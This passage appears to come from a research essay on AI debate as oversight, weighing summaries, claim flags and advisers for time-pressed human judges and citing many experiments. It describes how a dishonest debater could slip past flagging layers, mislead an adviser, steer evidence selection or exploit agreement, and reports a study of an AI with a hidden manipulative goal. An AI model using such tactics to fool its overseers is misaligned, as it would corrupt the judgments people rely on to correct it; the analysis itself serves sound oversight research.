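Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if a valid debate exists, and a circuit of *m* gates can carry out its judge's decision procedure, the debaters can cross-examine that procedure too, and the judge needs to read only log₂ *m* + 3 bits. In principle, the company could treat the summarizer as part of the procedure and check, with little reading, that it ran as intended. But the result holds only if the honest side could already win under that procedure. If the summarizer drops turn 23 when working as designed, the check will only confirm that it worked as designed.

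The theorem also rests on assumptions that real debates may not meet. In it, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge must read when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge is an opaque model, and whether debates between actual language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

### Letting the opponent contest the summary

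The most direct fix would be for the company to show both debaters the draft page and let each add up to 150 words, including passages the summary left out. The critic would then quote its own turn 23 and explain why it decides the case. This would add up to 300 words per debate, or a minute and a half of reading. Over 300 debates, the judges' weekly reading would rise from 10 hours to 17.5, still far below the 100 hours that full transcripts would take.

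The dishonest debater also gets 150 words and may use them to complain about a fair summary. In cross-examination, a false complaint loses Bob the debate because the judge can check the gate with certainty, but a judge reading ordinary prose often can't tell whether an omitted passage mattered. Penalizing every failed complaint would discourage frivolous ones but, as with audits, would also punish honest debaters for the judge's mistakes. Human judges' bias toward confident or fluent writing would also affect which complaints succeed.

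The right to contest works only if the honest debater recognises the decisive point and explains it briefly. The judge must also still be undecided, which is a reason to put the debaters' passages before the summary.

### Checking quotations

A computer can check a quotation without judging the argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used such a check in debates about stories that the judges had not read. When a debater quoted the story, a program searched the text for the exact words and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations, and limited each debate to 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without a debate. The quotation check was only one part of this set-up, so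 the improvement can't all be attributed to it.

The company could do the same with every quotation, comparing those in a summary with the transcript and those in the debate with the paper. Checking whether two strings of text are identical takes almost no computation, and no argument can change the result. The check would stop a summarizer from attributing words to the critic that the critic never wrote.

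But an exact quotation can still mislead by leaving out context. The defender may quote a sentence about the speed-up and omit the next one, which describes the baseline's settings. The program marks the quotation as verified, and a hurried judge may take that as approval of the claim. The critic can answer by quoting the omitted sentence, provided the reply reaches the judge. Quotations also take more space than paraphrases, and the program can check them only if the original text is available.

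A shortened text can keep the original wording and still change the meaning. Lee and colleagues tested LLMLingua, a tool that deletes the words it scores as least informative and leaves the rest unchanged. It changed about 50% of the ratings for quarterly reports and 60% for earnings calls, more than any other method in the comparison. Whole sentences would probably preserve the meaning better than such fragments, but someone still has to choose which sentences to include.

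### Keeping the full transcript open

The company could put a link to all forty turns beside the summary. This takes little work to build, but it protects the judge only if the judge opens it.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how people combine a summary with its sources. 278 people rated four products after reading an AI summary and then four customer reviews, or the reviews and then the summary. The researchers sometimes made the summary and reviews conflict. Their estimates imply that the summary moved attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, and by about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had a similar influence in either position and could undo an impression the summary had created. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more.

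This is encouraging for judges who read the original, and it suggests that they should see some of it before the summary. But the experiment showed every participant four short reviews. A debate judge would have to choose to open a 4,000-word transcript after reading a one-page summary that seemed complete, and would have the least reason to do so when the summary hid the problem well. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it.

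The company could instead require judges to read a random tenth of the debates in full. That would take 10 more hours a week, as long as it takes to read all 300 summaries. It would also let the company measure the summarizer's effect on verdicts as Lee and colleagues did, by comparing verdicts based on the summary with verdicts based on the whole debate. Two judges can disagree even when they read the same transcript, so the company would need to measure that disagreement separately and subtract it. Linking each sentence of the summary to the turns behind it would save time, but the links can't lead the judge to a turn that the summary omits.

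### Resolving disagreements before the judge reads

Another way to save the judge's time is to have the two AI systems settle what they can between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In each of up to five rounds, both models identified the central point of disagreement (the "crux"), then each kept its answer or adopted the other's. A much weaker model read the exchange and gave the verdict.

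| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, but its gain over other methods was less consistent. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge did better after reading two separate sets of arguments with no interaction than with cooperation. Always following the stronger model would also have worked slightly better than cooperation on average, but a judge may not know which model is stronger. Cooperation helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

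The judge contributed very little to these results. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. Nearly all its errors therefore came from cases in which both models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. The judge treated the models' agreement, which works like an extremely short summary, as the verdict.

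Jiang and colleagues assume both models are honestly looking for the truth, and say a dishonest one could undermine either method. A debater rewarded for defending the wrong answer has no reason to give it up, but gains a lot if its opponent gives in. Once the critic accepts the defender's account of the baseline, the judge reads that the two sides agree, and nobody is left to object. The company could keep the useful part by asking both sides to identify the crux without asking them to agree on the answer. The judge would then have a short, specific dispute to examine, and the critic could still point to turn 23.

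## Flags: marking claims as doubtful

Unlike a summary, flags leave the debate intact and only show a judge with little time where to look first. In the debate about the badly tuned baseline, the most useful flag would mark the defender's claim that the new method caused the speed-up.

The layer can miss a false claim or flag a true one. Its hit rate is the share of false claims it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it flags. Both rates affect how far a judge can trust unflagged claims.

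### What a missing flag means

Suppose the debate contains 100 claims, of which 30 are false, and the layer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 24 of the false claims and 7 of the true ones. Of the 69 claims without a flag, 6 are false, or 8.7%. Any claim had a 30% chance of being false before the judge saw the flags, so a missing flag is evidence in a claim's favour. With *p* for the share of claims that are false, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general rule is:

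*share of unflagged claims that are false = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

Now suppose the defender has learned to word its lies so that the layer's hit rate falls to 20%, and it flags only 6 of the 30 false claims. The other 24 are among the 87 unflagged claims, so 27.6% of unflagged claims are false. A missing flag is now almost worthless as evidence that a claim is true, but the judge still trusts the old figure of 8.7%.

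Someone might notice that the number of flags has dropped from 31 to 13, but the obvious explanation is that the debate was unusually honest. At the old error rates, the layer would produce 13 flags if only about 4 of the 100 claims were false. A judge who worked backwards from the flags and those rates would conclude that about 1% of the unflagged claims were false.

These averages also don't show how the two sides differ. For example, each debater might make 50 claims, with all 30 false ones coming from the defender.

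| | Hit rate 80% | Hit rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the defender's claims | 26 | 8 |
| Flags on the critic's claims | 5 | 5 |
| False claims among all unflagged claims | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| False claims among the defender's unflagged claims | 25% | 57% |

At the higher hit rate, a judge could tell which side to distrust by counting the flags. At the lower rate, the two sides' counts are nearly the same, and most of the defender's unflagged claims are false.

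### Lies that get no flag

A fall from 80% to 20% is realistic, because the hit rates of existing systems vary this much between kinds of error even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had models plant 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested whether twelve AI reviewers could find them. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 79.5% of the numerical errors but only 18.2% of the errors about what a cited paper had found. A debater could therefore cause a similar drop by supporting a false claim with a citation instead of a number. The gap was smaller on machine-learning papers (91.1% against 57.8%), possibly because the models knew that literature better. The exact rates are uncertain because each field had only 15 papers.

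Some citation errors got through because the reviewer never opened the cited paper. One system that always retrieved the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also download papers but never did in these runs, and it caught 26.7%. The company could have its layer mark which claims it has checked, so that judges don't mistake an unchecked claim for one that passed.

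Omissions are harder to flag because there may be no false sentence to mark. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting it. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one, Litvak removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions.

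The same could happen with the badly tuned baseline. If the defender never mentions how the researchers chose the old method's settings, the layer has nothing to flag in the defender's turns. The critic, unlike the layer, can write the missing sentence itself.

Readers tend to treat a missing warning as approval. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some fake headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a survey of 1,354 people with labels that identified AI-generated images. The labels made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, even though such labels indicate only how an image was made, not whether the claim is true. Neither study involved debates,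 but a judge in a hurry has the same reason to check unflagged claims less carefully.

One possible remedy is to let judges read the debate before they see the flags. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool that highlights fallacies in online text, suggests this order after a participant worried that people would assume unflagged text was fine. But it also notes that people may resist correction once they have formed an opinion.

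### Flags on true claims

In the example with an 80% hit rate, 24 of the 31 flags are right, or 77%. A judge who knows this figure will reasonably treat a flagged claim as probably false. But all five flags on the critic's claims are wrong, because everything the critic says is true. If one of those flags is on turn 23, where the critic points out that nobody tuned the old method, the judge has a reason to distrust the statement that should decide the case.

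The defender cannot place that flag itself, but the layer also reads the defender's replies, and a confident denial may be enough to make a true claim look doubtful. This could harm the honest side considerably. Participants in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues were more hesitant to believe true claims when the image carried a label. The same paper cites work by Hameleers and Marquart showing that maliciously assigned misinformation labels can make authentic content less credible.

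Current systems raise false flags more often in some subjects than in others. Zubeldia and colleagues counted the flags on papers in which they had planted no errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these were clearly false. Across the leading systems, however, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. These are shares of flags, not of true claims, so they can't be used as the false-alarm rate in the formula above.

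The share of flags that are right also depends on how common false claims are. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people confirmed 83.2% of the mistakes that an AI checker reported in published AI papers, where real mistakes were plentiful. The checker found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers planted. By contrast, only 4.8% of the peer-review comments examined in *PremiseCheck* (2026) contained a factual error. At that rate, a layer that flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones would be right in only 29% of its flags. The layer's flags therefore deserve much less trust in a mostly honest debate than in a dishonest one, but the judge doesn't know in advance which kind of debate it is.

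### More flags than a judge can check

If checking a flag takes two minutes, 31 flags take about an hour, three times as long as reading the transcript. A judge with 20 minutes can check ten. If the judge picks them at random, there is a 32% chance of checking a flag on the decisive claim. Suppose the defender's turns are full of minor statements that look doubtful, and the number of flags triples to 93. The layer still flags the decisive claim, but the judge's chance of checking it falls to 11%.

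Operators may cause this problem themselves by trying to raise the hit rate. In Litvak's test, systems that caught more planted errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments on the ten papers, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right, and some probably identified real problems in the original papers. A judge using GPT-5.5 would still have had to go through about 50 comments per paper.

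Ranking the flags helps. *PremiseCheck* simulated an editor who reads only the three most suspicious comments on each paper. When its method ranked the comments by testing their factual premises, the editor found an error in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% when GPT-5.5 rated each comment as a whole. Another option is to limit the number of flags. The AI reviewers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) could make at most five criticisms of a paper, starting with the most important. A limit saves the judge's time, but a debater then only has to keep the decisive claim out of the top five.

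Choosing which claims to check can matter more than skill at checking them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked AI-written company briefs by looking up individual figures in the financial statements. With one lookup per brief it caught a third of the planted errors, and with nine it caught all of them. It never missed an error in a figure it had looked up. Human judges will be less reliable, but they too can only find errors in the claims they choose to check.

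### When criticism improves a judge's verdicts

A correct flag on the right claim helps only if the judge uses it well. The most detailed evidence comes from tests by Elasky and colleagues, in which a critic agreed or disagreed with a proposed answer. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and a weaker model gave the verdict after two rounds of speeches. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer, not an assigned one.

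The tasks were 976 programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, each with one exact solution. The researchers therefore knew which answers were right. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Because both verdicts count equally, a judge that accepts every answer does badly.

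The critic's disagreement is much like a flag on the whole answer, so the published counts also give each critic's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The last column shows how often the judge did some of its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Critic's hit rate | Critic's false alarms | Judge's checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
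| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 73% | 5% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 78% | 1% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 49% | 3% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 47% | 4% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 63% | 16% | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two results are not, although the experiment could have missed a real effect smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

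Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps the judge only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Opus and gpt-oss critics caught almost the same share of wrong answers, but only the Opus judge improved. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answer, it was wrong 37% of the time, while its critic was wrong 22% of the time. For gpt-oss-20B the figures were 17% and 20%, so its critic had nothing to add on average.

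A better judge therefore gains less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points, because the judge now did better in consultancy. Flags are most useful to judges who would do badly alone, but those judges are probably also the least able to recognise a bad flag.

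Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that improved, removing all later speeches left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. This suggests that flags, which are also short, single criticisms, may help if they come with a reason the judge can check.

### Checking a claim or accepting testimony

The second condition is that the judge checks the criticism rather than treating it as testimony. If a debater says "this program fails when the input is 0", the judge works out what the program does with 0 instead of weighing the claim against the proposer's denial. A dishonest debater can produce convincing testimony for either side, but it can't change the result of the calculation.

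In one problem that Elasky and colleagues describe, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total, but it accepted totals that were too small for any such tree. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the smallest possible total, the judge checked this itself using three nodes and a total of 3, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

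In another case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. In the transcript, the critic identified this input as a problem, but the gpt-oss judge never checked the objection against the code. The judge wrote a table incorrectly stating that the program treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

This judge checked least often when it saw only the critic's first statement, the set-up closest to a flag. Its rate of checking fell from 67% when it saw the answer alone to 16% when it also saw that statement. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. These rates cover only correct verdicts and rely on another model's classification of the judges' behaviour, which no person had verified. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

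A judge that accepts testimony will also accept invented problems. On one puzzle, the critic found the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's answer as a 7 and called it an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the accusation. On a programming problem, another critic skipped a step while tracing correct code and reported that the code gave −1 instead of 3. Objections to correct answers made up at most 2% of the critics' decisions on puzzles, but 3% to 11% on code. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a wrong trace can convince a judge that does not run the program. The company's judges similarly can't rerun the paper's experiments during a 20-minute review.

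Nobody had trained these critics to mislead. The instructions for the tree problem, for example, described a collaborative review in which the critic could win by agreeing with a correct answer. A critic trained to win regardless of the truth could invent objections far more often.

### People working with model critics

In an early test of model critics with human reviewers, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to find faults in summaries, some of which were deliberately misleading. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time, still less than half, when they also saw eight criticisms from a model. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so they did not find more flaws just by accepting more bad criticisms.

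The reviewers edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used. The experiment doesn't show whether they checked the rest and found them good enough or accepted them without checking. The models also seemed able to recognise some bad answers without being able to describe the flaw, which is another source of missing flags. A flagging layer could likewise give a whole debate a low score without marking the sentence responsible.

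In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find faults in computer code. It caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. It also invented more bugs than they did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include false or trivial claims. When people edited CriticGPT's output, the result contained fewer false flags than CriticGPT produced alone, but more than people produced without it.

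The people who planted bugs for McAleese and colleagues could try each bug on a model critic, and had instructions to confirm that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for the researchers. A dishonest debater could learn which errors critics miss in the same way, and it gets far more than three attempts during training.

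In a further test, McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on answers that a first human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critic's comments, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who worked without a critic gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first called flawless. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted the critic's claims without checking them.

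Later human studies add little about whether people check what a model flags. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, but we would expect this narrower spread if reading the same list of problems leads people towards the same view. There seems to be no published experiment in which people judge debates flagged by a model, let alone debates in which one side has learned to avoid being flagged.

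### An audit before deployment

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose a two-step audit. First, the auditor compares the critic's accuracy with the judge's accuracy when working alone, using a small set of cases with known answers that are similar to those the system will handle. If the critic is no more accurate, its criticism is unlikely to help. Second, the auditor runs some short debates and examines whether the judge checks the critic's claims or only paraphrases them.

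The company could do the same with its flagging layer and its human judges. To test the judges, it could plant a few wrong flags, count how many they reject, and record whether they open the relevant passage of the paper before deciding. Judges who accept most of the wrong flags without checking the passage are relying too heavily on the layer, and making it more accurate would not fix that. The audit should also report hit rates separately for citations, numbers and other kinds of claim, because a good average can hide a weak spot that debaters will find.

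As with triage, old test cases don't show what debaters have learned since, so the company also needs to check a random sample of unflagged claims from current debates. In a sample of 50, a careful reviewer should find about 4 false claims at the old hit rate and about 14 at the new one, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Even a reviewer who recognised only half of the false claims would find about 2 at the old rate and 7 at the new one.

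*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks in the US food-assistance programme, and its results support keeping some review of unflagged cases. When ordinary reviewers could still examine those cases, the outcome depended less on how many errors the AI flagged. But flagged cases got no second review, so mistakes in handling them did more damage. The company should therefore include some flagged claims in its sample too, especially those where the judge sided with the flag and against the debater.

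## Advice: verdicts, confidence and evidence shown to the judge

Advice can answer the whole question for the judge, whereas a flag points to one claim. After forty turns about the badly tuned baseline, the judge might see a box beside the transcript with the adviser's verdict that the speed-up is genuine, at 85% confidence. If that verdict rests on the defender's argument, the judge can mistake the argument for an independent finding, as can also happen with a summary.

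A dishonest debater can influence the judge by persuading the adviser. The critic can object to everything the defender says, but it cannot answer advice that arrives after the last turn.

### Persuading the adviser

Even an adviser that can check claims for itself may be misled by a false report of an expert's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. In some runs, the researchers added a false note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it, depending on the model and the type of task.

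In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the supposed expert, so more checking would not have solved the problem. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The researchers designed the note to measure bias, not to imitate an attack, and a debater could not add text to the adviser's instructions. A note in the middle of the record under review, which is closer to what a debater could do, moved verdicts about half as much.

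*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) held the quality of recommendations fixed and found that model overseers changed their threshold for accepting a recommendation when they also saw a record of the steps behind it. Debaters choose how much of their working to show, so they may have some control over that threshold.

### What advice can contain

The adviser can offer a verdict, a confidence score, its reasoning, selected evidence or raw search results. These differ in how much the judge has to accept without checking.

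A judge can check an adviser's verdict or confidence score only by working through the debate independently. The adviser's reasoning is easier to inspect, but it may be the defender's argument in more neutral words if the defender has persuaded the adviser.

Selected evidence consists of quotations, such as the paper's table of running times and its paragraph on the old method's settings. The judge can read them and disagree with the adviser's conclusion, but cannot see which passages the adviser left out. Raw search results give the judge more to read and the adviser less control over the selection, although the adviser still decides what to search for.

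### Which forms of advice cause over-reliance

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues compared these forms. Nine groups of online workers saw different parts of the model's output, and a tenth group worked without assistance. The groups averaged 72 people. The main results cover the 280 low-confidence sentences from the triage example.

Only one form of assistance improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%). Six other forms used different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, and their small gains could have been due to chance.

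Those small averages hide large effects in opposite directions:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) | 69.8% |

Over-reliance means following a model's advice even when it is wrong. Unassisted people make some of the same mistakes, so Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences the model got wrong. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did about 16 points worse than unassisted raters. The gap was similar when they also saw a confidence score, and smaller when they saw only the verdict and confidence score. With the verdict alone, the gap was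 not statistically significant.

Raters saw low confidence scores on all of these sentences and still followed the assistant. Repeated warnings that the assistant could be wrong did not stop them either. In a separate test, raters still over-relied on it when offered double their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

Evidence alone may have worked better because a model can find useful passages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees only the passages has a chance to draw the right one. But the researchers classified cases by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was sound, so the study cannot confirm this explanation.

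Jain and colleagues then recruited 264 people to provide more ratings with evidence-only assistance. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Triage with these votes gave 91.3% accuracy over the full set, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters.

Some of that two-point gain may come from practice. The 89.3% came from the study's first round, and the 91.3% came from a later round that earlier participants could join.

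### How practice changes the result

A later wave of the study supports this suspicion. Unassisted raters were now right on 74.1% of the same 280 sentences, close to the 75.1% that individual raters with evidence had scored in the 91.3% round. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unassisted raters.

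The combined accuracy of people and model followed the same pattern. It was 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

The company's judges would work on debates every week, so they would soon resemble the practised raters. Advice that helped during a short trial could later make them less accurate. To detect this, the company would have to continue withholding advice from some judges and comparing their accuracy with the others'. Advice also takes time to read, and every form that Jain and colleagues tested made raters slower.

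### Does research protect people from bad advice?

The fact-checkers spent only a few minutes on each sentence, so more time might help people notice an adviser's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies relevant to this, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered each question alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, was right on exactly three out of four.

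Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its original answers. Participants who saw arguments for both sides scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly affect how much people improved.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

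The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so about 16 hours of research per person did no better than accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Ten other people used no AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study, though ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

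Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), includes participants' explanations. Several had found nothing that contradicted the model and treated this as support for its answer. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Poor guidance may be part of the reason. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer. First-wave participants who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave, which had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

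Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants did better when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They may have answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the model does not, even if they cannot recognise a bad argument.

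Results were better in a realistic legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. Reviewers accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from good recommendations than they lost from bad ones. Reviewers with AI assistance generally did better than either the AI alone or unassisted people. People can therefore rely too much on an adviser and still benefit overall, provided it is right often enough, which a dishonest debater would try to prevent.

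### Deliberately misleading advice

The adviser in those studies made honest mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead told a model to argue for answers they had chosen, including false ones. This resembles a debate in which a debater has already persuaded the adviser, except that the participants heard no critic.

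In the most relevant of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. For the first four, the assistant was either right every time or wrong every time. The fifth was a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant now argued for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the questions with the assistant, this is how many adopted the false answer:

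| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Student never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |
| Student learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |

Without feedback, students could not tell a reliable assistant from one that had been wrong every time (the difference between 38% and 48% is not significant). With feedback they could, but the feedback helped only students whose assistant had been unreliable. The assistant's final lie was much more effective when its earlier advice had been good.

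That matters for a debate adviser because it may well be right on most ordinary debates. Judges who see this over time have good reason to trust it, which helps any debater who can mislead the adviser.

In the experiment, a verdict was also more persuasive when it came with an argument. After a conversation, 42% of students adopted the false answer, compared with 17% when they saw only a line stating the supposed answer. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, model advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

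Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured trust rather than decisions. They showed 205 people right and wrong answers from an AI, both explained in the same range of styles. When participants based their trust mainly on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Knowledge of the subject offered some protection, but debate is meant for questions the judge knows less about than the debaters do.

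An adviser can also protect people from manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest, with help from an AI. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time when participants had no other help, and 30.4% when a second model, the "warden", monitored the conversation and privately advised them. The warden was the weaker of the two models.

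The warden sometimes also raised suspicions about honest assistants, which reduced good decisions in those conversations by 8.6 points. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warden helps overall when more than about 20% of conversations involve manipulation (8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0)). A debate with assigned sides always includes a dishonest debater, so this comparison favours using an adviser. But the manipulative AI was only trying to persuade the user, while a debater in training would also have a reason to fool the adviser.

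### Evidence-only advice under attack

The results from Jain and colleagues give a rough idea of how much harm such an attack could do. Compared with no assistance, the model's full explanation and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points where the model was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. At those rates, the advice helps only if the model is right in more than about 53% of cases. It was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences, so a debater could cancel the benefit by flipping 21 of those correct verdicts, or about one in eight. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the false note overturned up to 40%.

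Evidence-only advice looks much safer by the same calculation. It raised accuracy by 8 points where the model was right and by 2.5 points where it was wrong, so changing the model's verdict from right to wrong would lower the judge's accuracy on the affected cases by only about 5.5 points. With the full explanation and verdict, the drop would be about 31 points.

This comparison assumes that the attack changes the adviser's verdict but not its choice of evidence. A debater who persuades the adviser that the baseline was fair may also persuade it that the paragraph about the old method's settings is irrelevant. The judge would then see only genuine quotations, all of which support the speed-up. Even if the verdict is removed, a debater could still influence the judge through the adviser's choice of evidence.

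Suppose ten passages in the paper bear on the dispute, and two of them reveal that nobody tuned the old method. If the adviser picks four at random, it has a one in three chance of missing both. If the defender has steered the choice, the adviser may miss both every time. Showing eight passages reduces the random chance to about 2%. Steering can't hide both revealing passages once the adviser has to show nine, but by then the judge is reading almost all ten.

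*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that no judge can recover a passage that the system never retrieved. A second model may not catch the problem either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges too rarely choose a verdict meant for conflicting or selectively presented evidence, even when their instructions offer it.

Raw search results would give debaters less room to steer the judge, but they did not help the raters in the fact-checking study, who also took longest over them. Evidence becomes useful through selection, which a debater can exploit. Its source also matters. The quotations in the fact-checking study came from websites with no stake in the rating, whereas much of the evidence in the company's debate would come from the disputed paper itself.

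As with summaries, the company could let each debater add passages to the selection. The defender then couldn't keep the decisive passage from the judge if the critic had noticed it.

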